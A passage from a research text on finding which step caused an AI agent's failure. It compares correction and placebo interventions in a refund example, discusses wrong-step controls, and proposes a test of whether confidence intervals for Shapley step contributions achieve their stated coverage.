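The refund case shows why we need both controls. As in our earlier example, the agent greets the customer before it reads the order. Suppose we insert the message "Check the refund policy before paying", which the agent always obeys, and have it redo all later decisions. Our placebo is a message with no advice. The table shows how often the agent avoids the wrong refund.

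| Message inserted before | Correction | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 100% | 91% | 9 points |
| Misreading (A) | 100% | 91% | 9 points |
| Skipped check (B) | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| Polite reply (C) | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Without the placebo, the correction seems equally effective at the first three steps. The placebo shows that when the correction comes before the greeting or the misreading, most of the success would have happened anyway. But the misreading still gets the same result as the harmless greeting, because the correction only addresses the policy check.

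The result of a wrong-step control depends on which step we choose. If we insert the correction before the greeting, it works as well as it does at B, and we might conclude that the location doesn't matter. If we insert it before the reply, it comes too late to help, which makes B look uniquely important. Testing wrong steps both before and after B would be better.

Canale and Soulis ran a similar control in their simulated back office. When they forced a strong diagnosing model to intervene at the last step, it scored 17.1 points lower than when it chose the step itself. The score already subtracts the placebo, and the model can't add advice in free text, so the choice of step matters. However, the last step is a weak control, since much of the damage may already be permanent by then. On existing labeled benchmarks, by contrast, they report that always naming the last step is correct 67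 to 96% of the time.

Their data also show that a placebo has to use the same step as the repair. Before the experiment, they restarted each failed run just before its first irreversible action and kept only failures where at most one of five restarts succeeded. These restarts had an average success rate of 3.5%, compared with the 27.7% reported earlier for placebos at random steps in the same failures. Part of this increase probably comes from selecting failures with few successes in a small sample, and part from restarting at different points.

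### Do the intervals cover the true value?

No published test appears to measure how often 95% intervals for Shapley contributions contain the true value in real agent runs. Shah's two artificial processes would suit a first test, but Shah reports only the estimates from them, not how often the intervals contained the exact values.

Two papers report related results, but neither runs such a test. *VERSE* compares its stated confidence that it named the right fault with how often it is right, and finds an average gap of 16 percentage points. That confidence is not an interval for a contribution. *Error Trace Regression*, which locates the root cause from unusual steps in a log, derives a formula for the variance of its estimate in large samples. The formula could be used to build an interval, but only a test can show whether that interval works with the amount of data available.

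*Before the Fall* uses replay to look for the shortest beginning of a run that leads to failure. Of 25 natural failures in simulated office and shop tasks, 7 gave unstable results, as did 23 of 50 runs with mild planted faults. These results suggest that replay often can't identify a clear turning point in real runs, so methods need to report uncertainty. We can't use them to judge whether a particular confidence interval is wide enough.

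For short runs, it would be practical to test directly how often the intervals contain the true contribution. With two events, we could re-run each of the three coalitions 2,000 times and divide the results into 200 small experiments with ten re-runs per coalition. We would calculate an interval in each experiment and count how many contain the contribution estimated from all the data. That estimate would have a standard error of about 0.008, compared with 0.11 in a small experiment, so we could use it in place of the true value. The measured coverage would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points.

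This test takes 6,000 re-runs, or about six hours at the speed of Zhang's household tasks. For eight events, it would take 510,000 re-runs and about three weeks. The test would not detect a biased judge or a faulty restoration, because the same error would affect both the intervals and the reference value.
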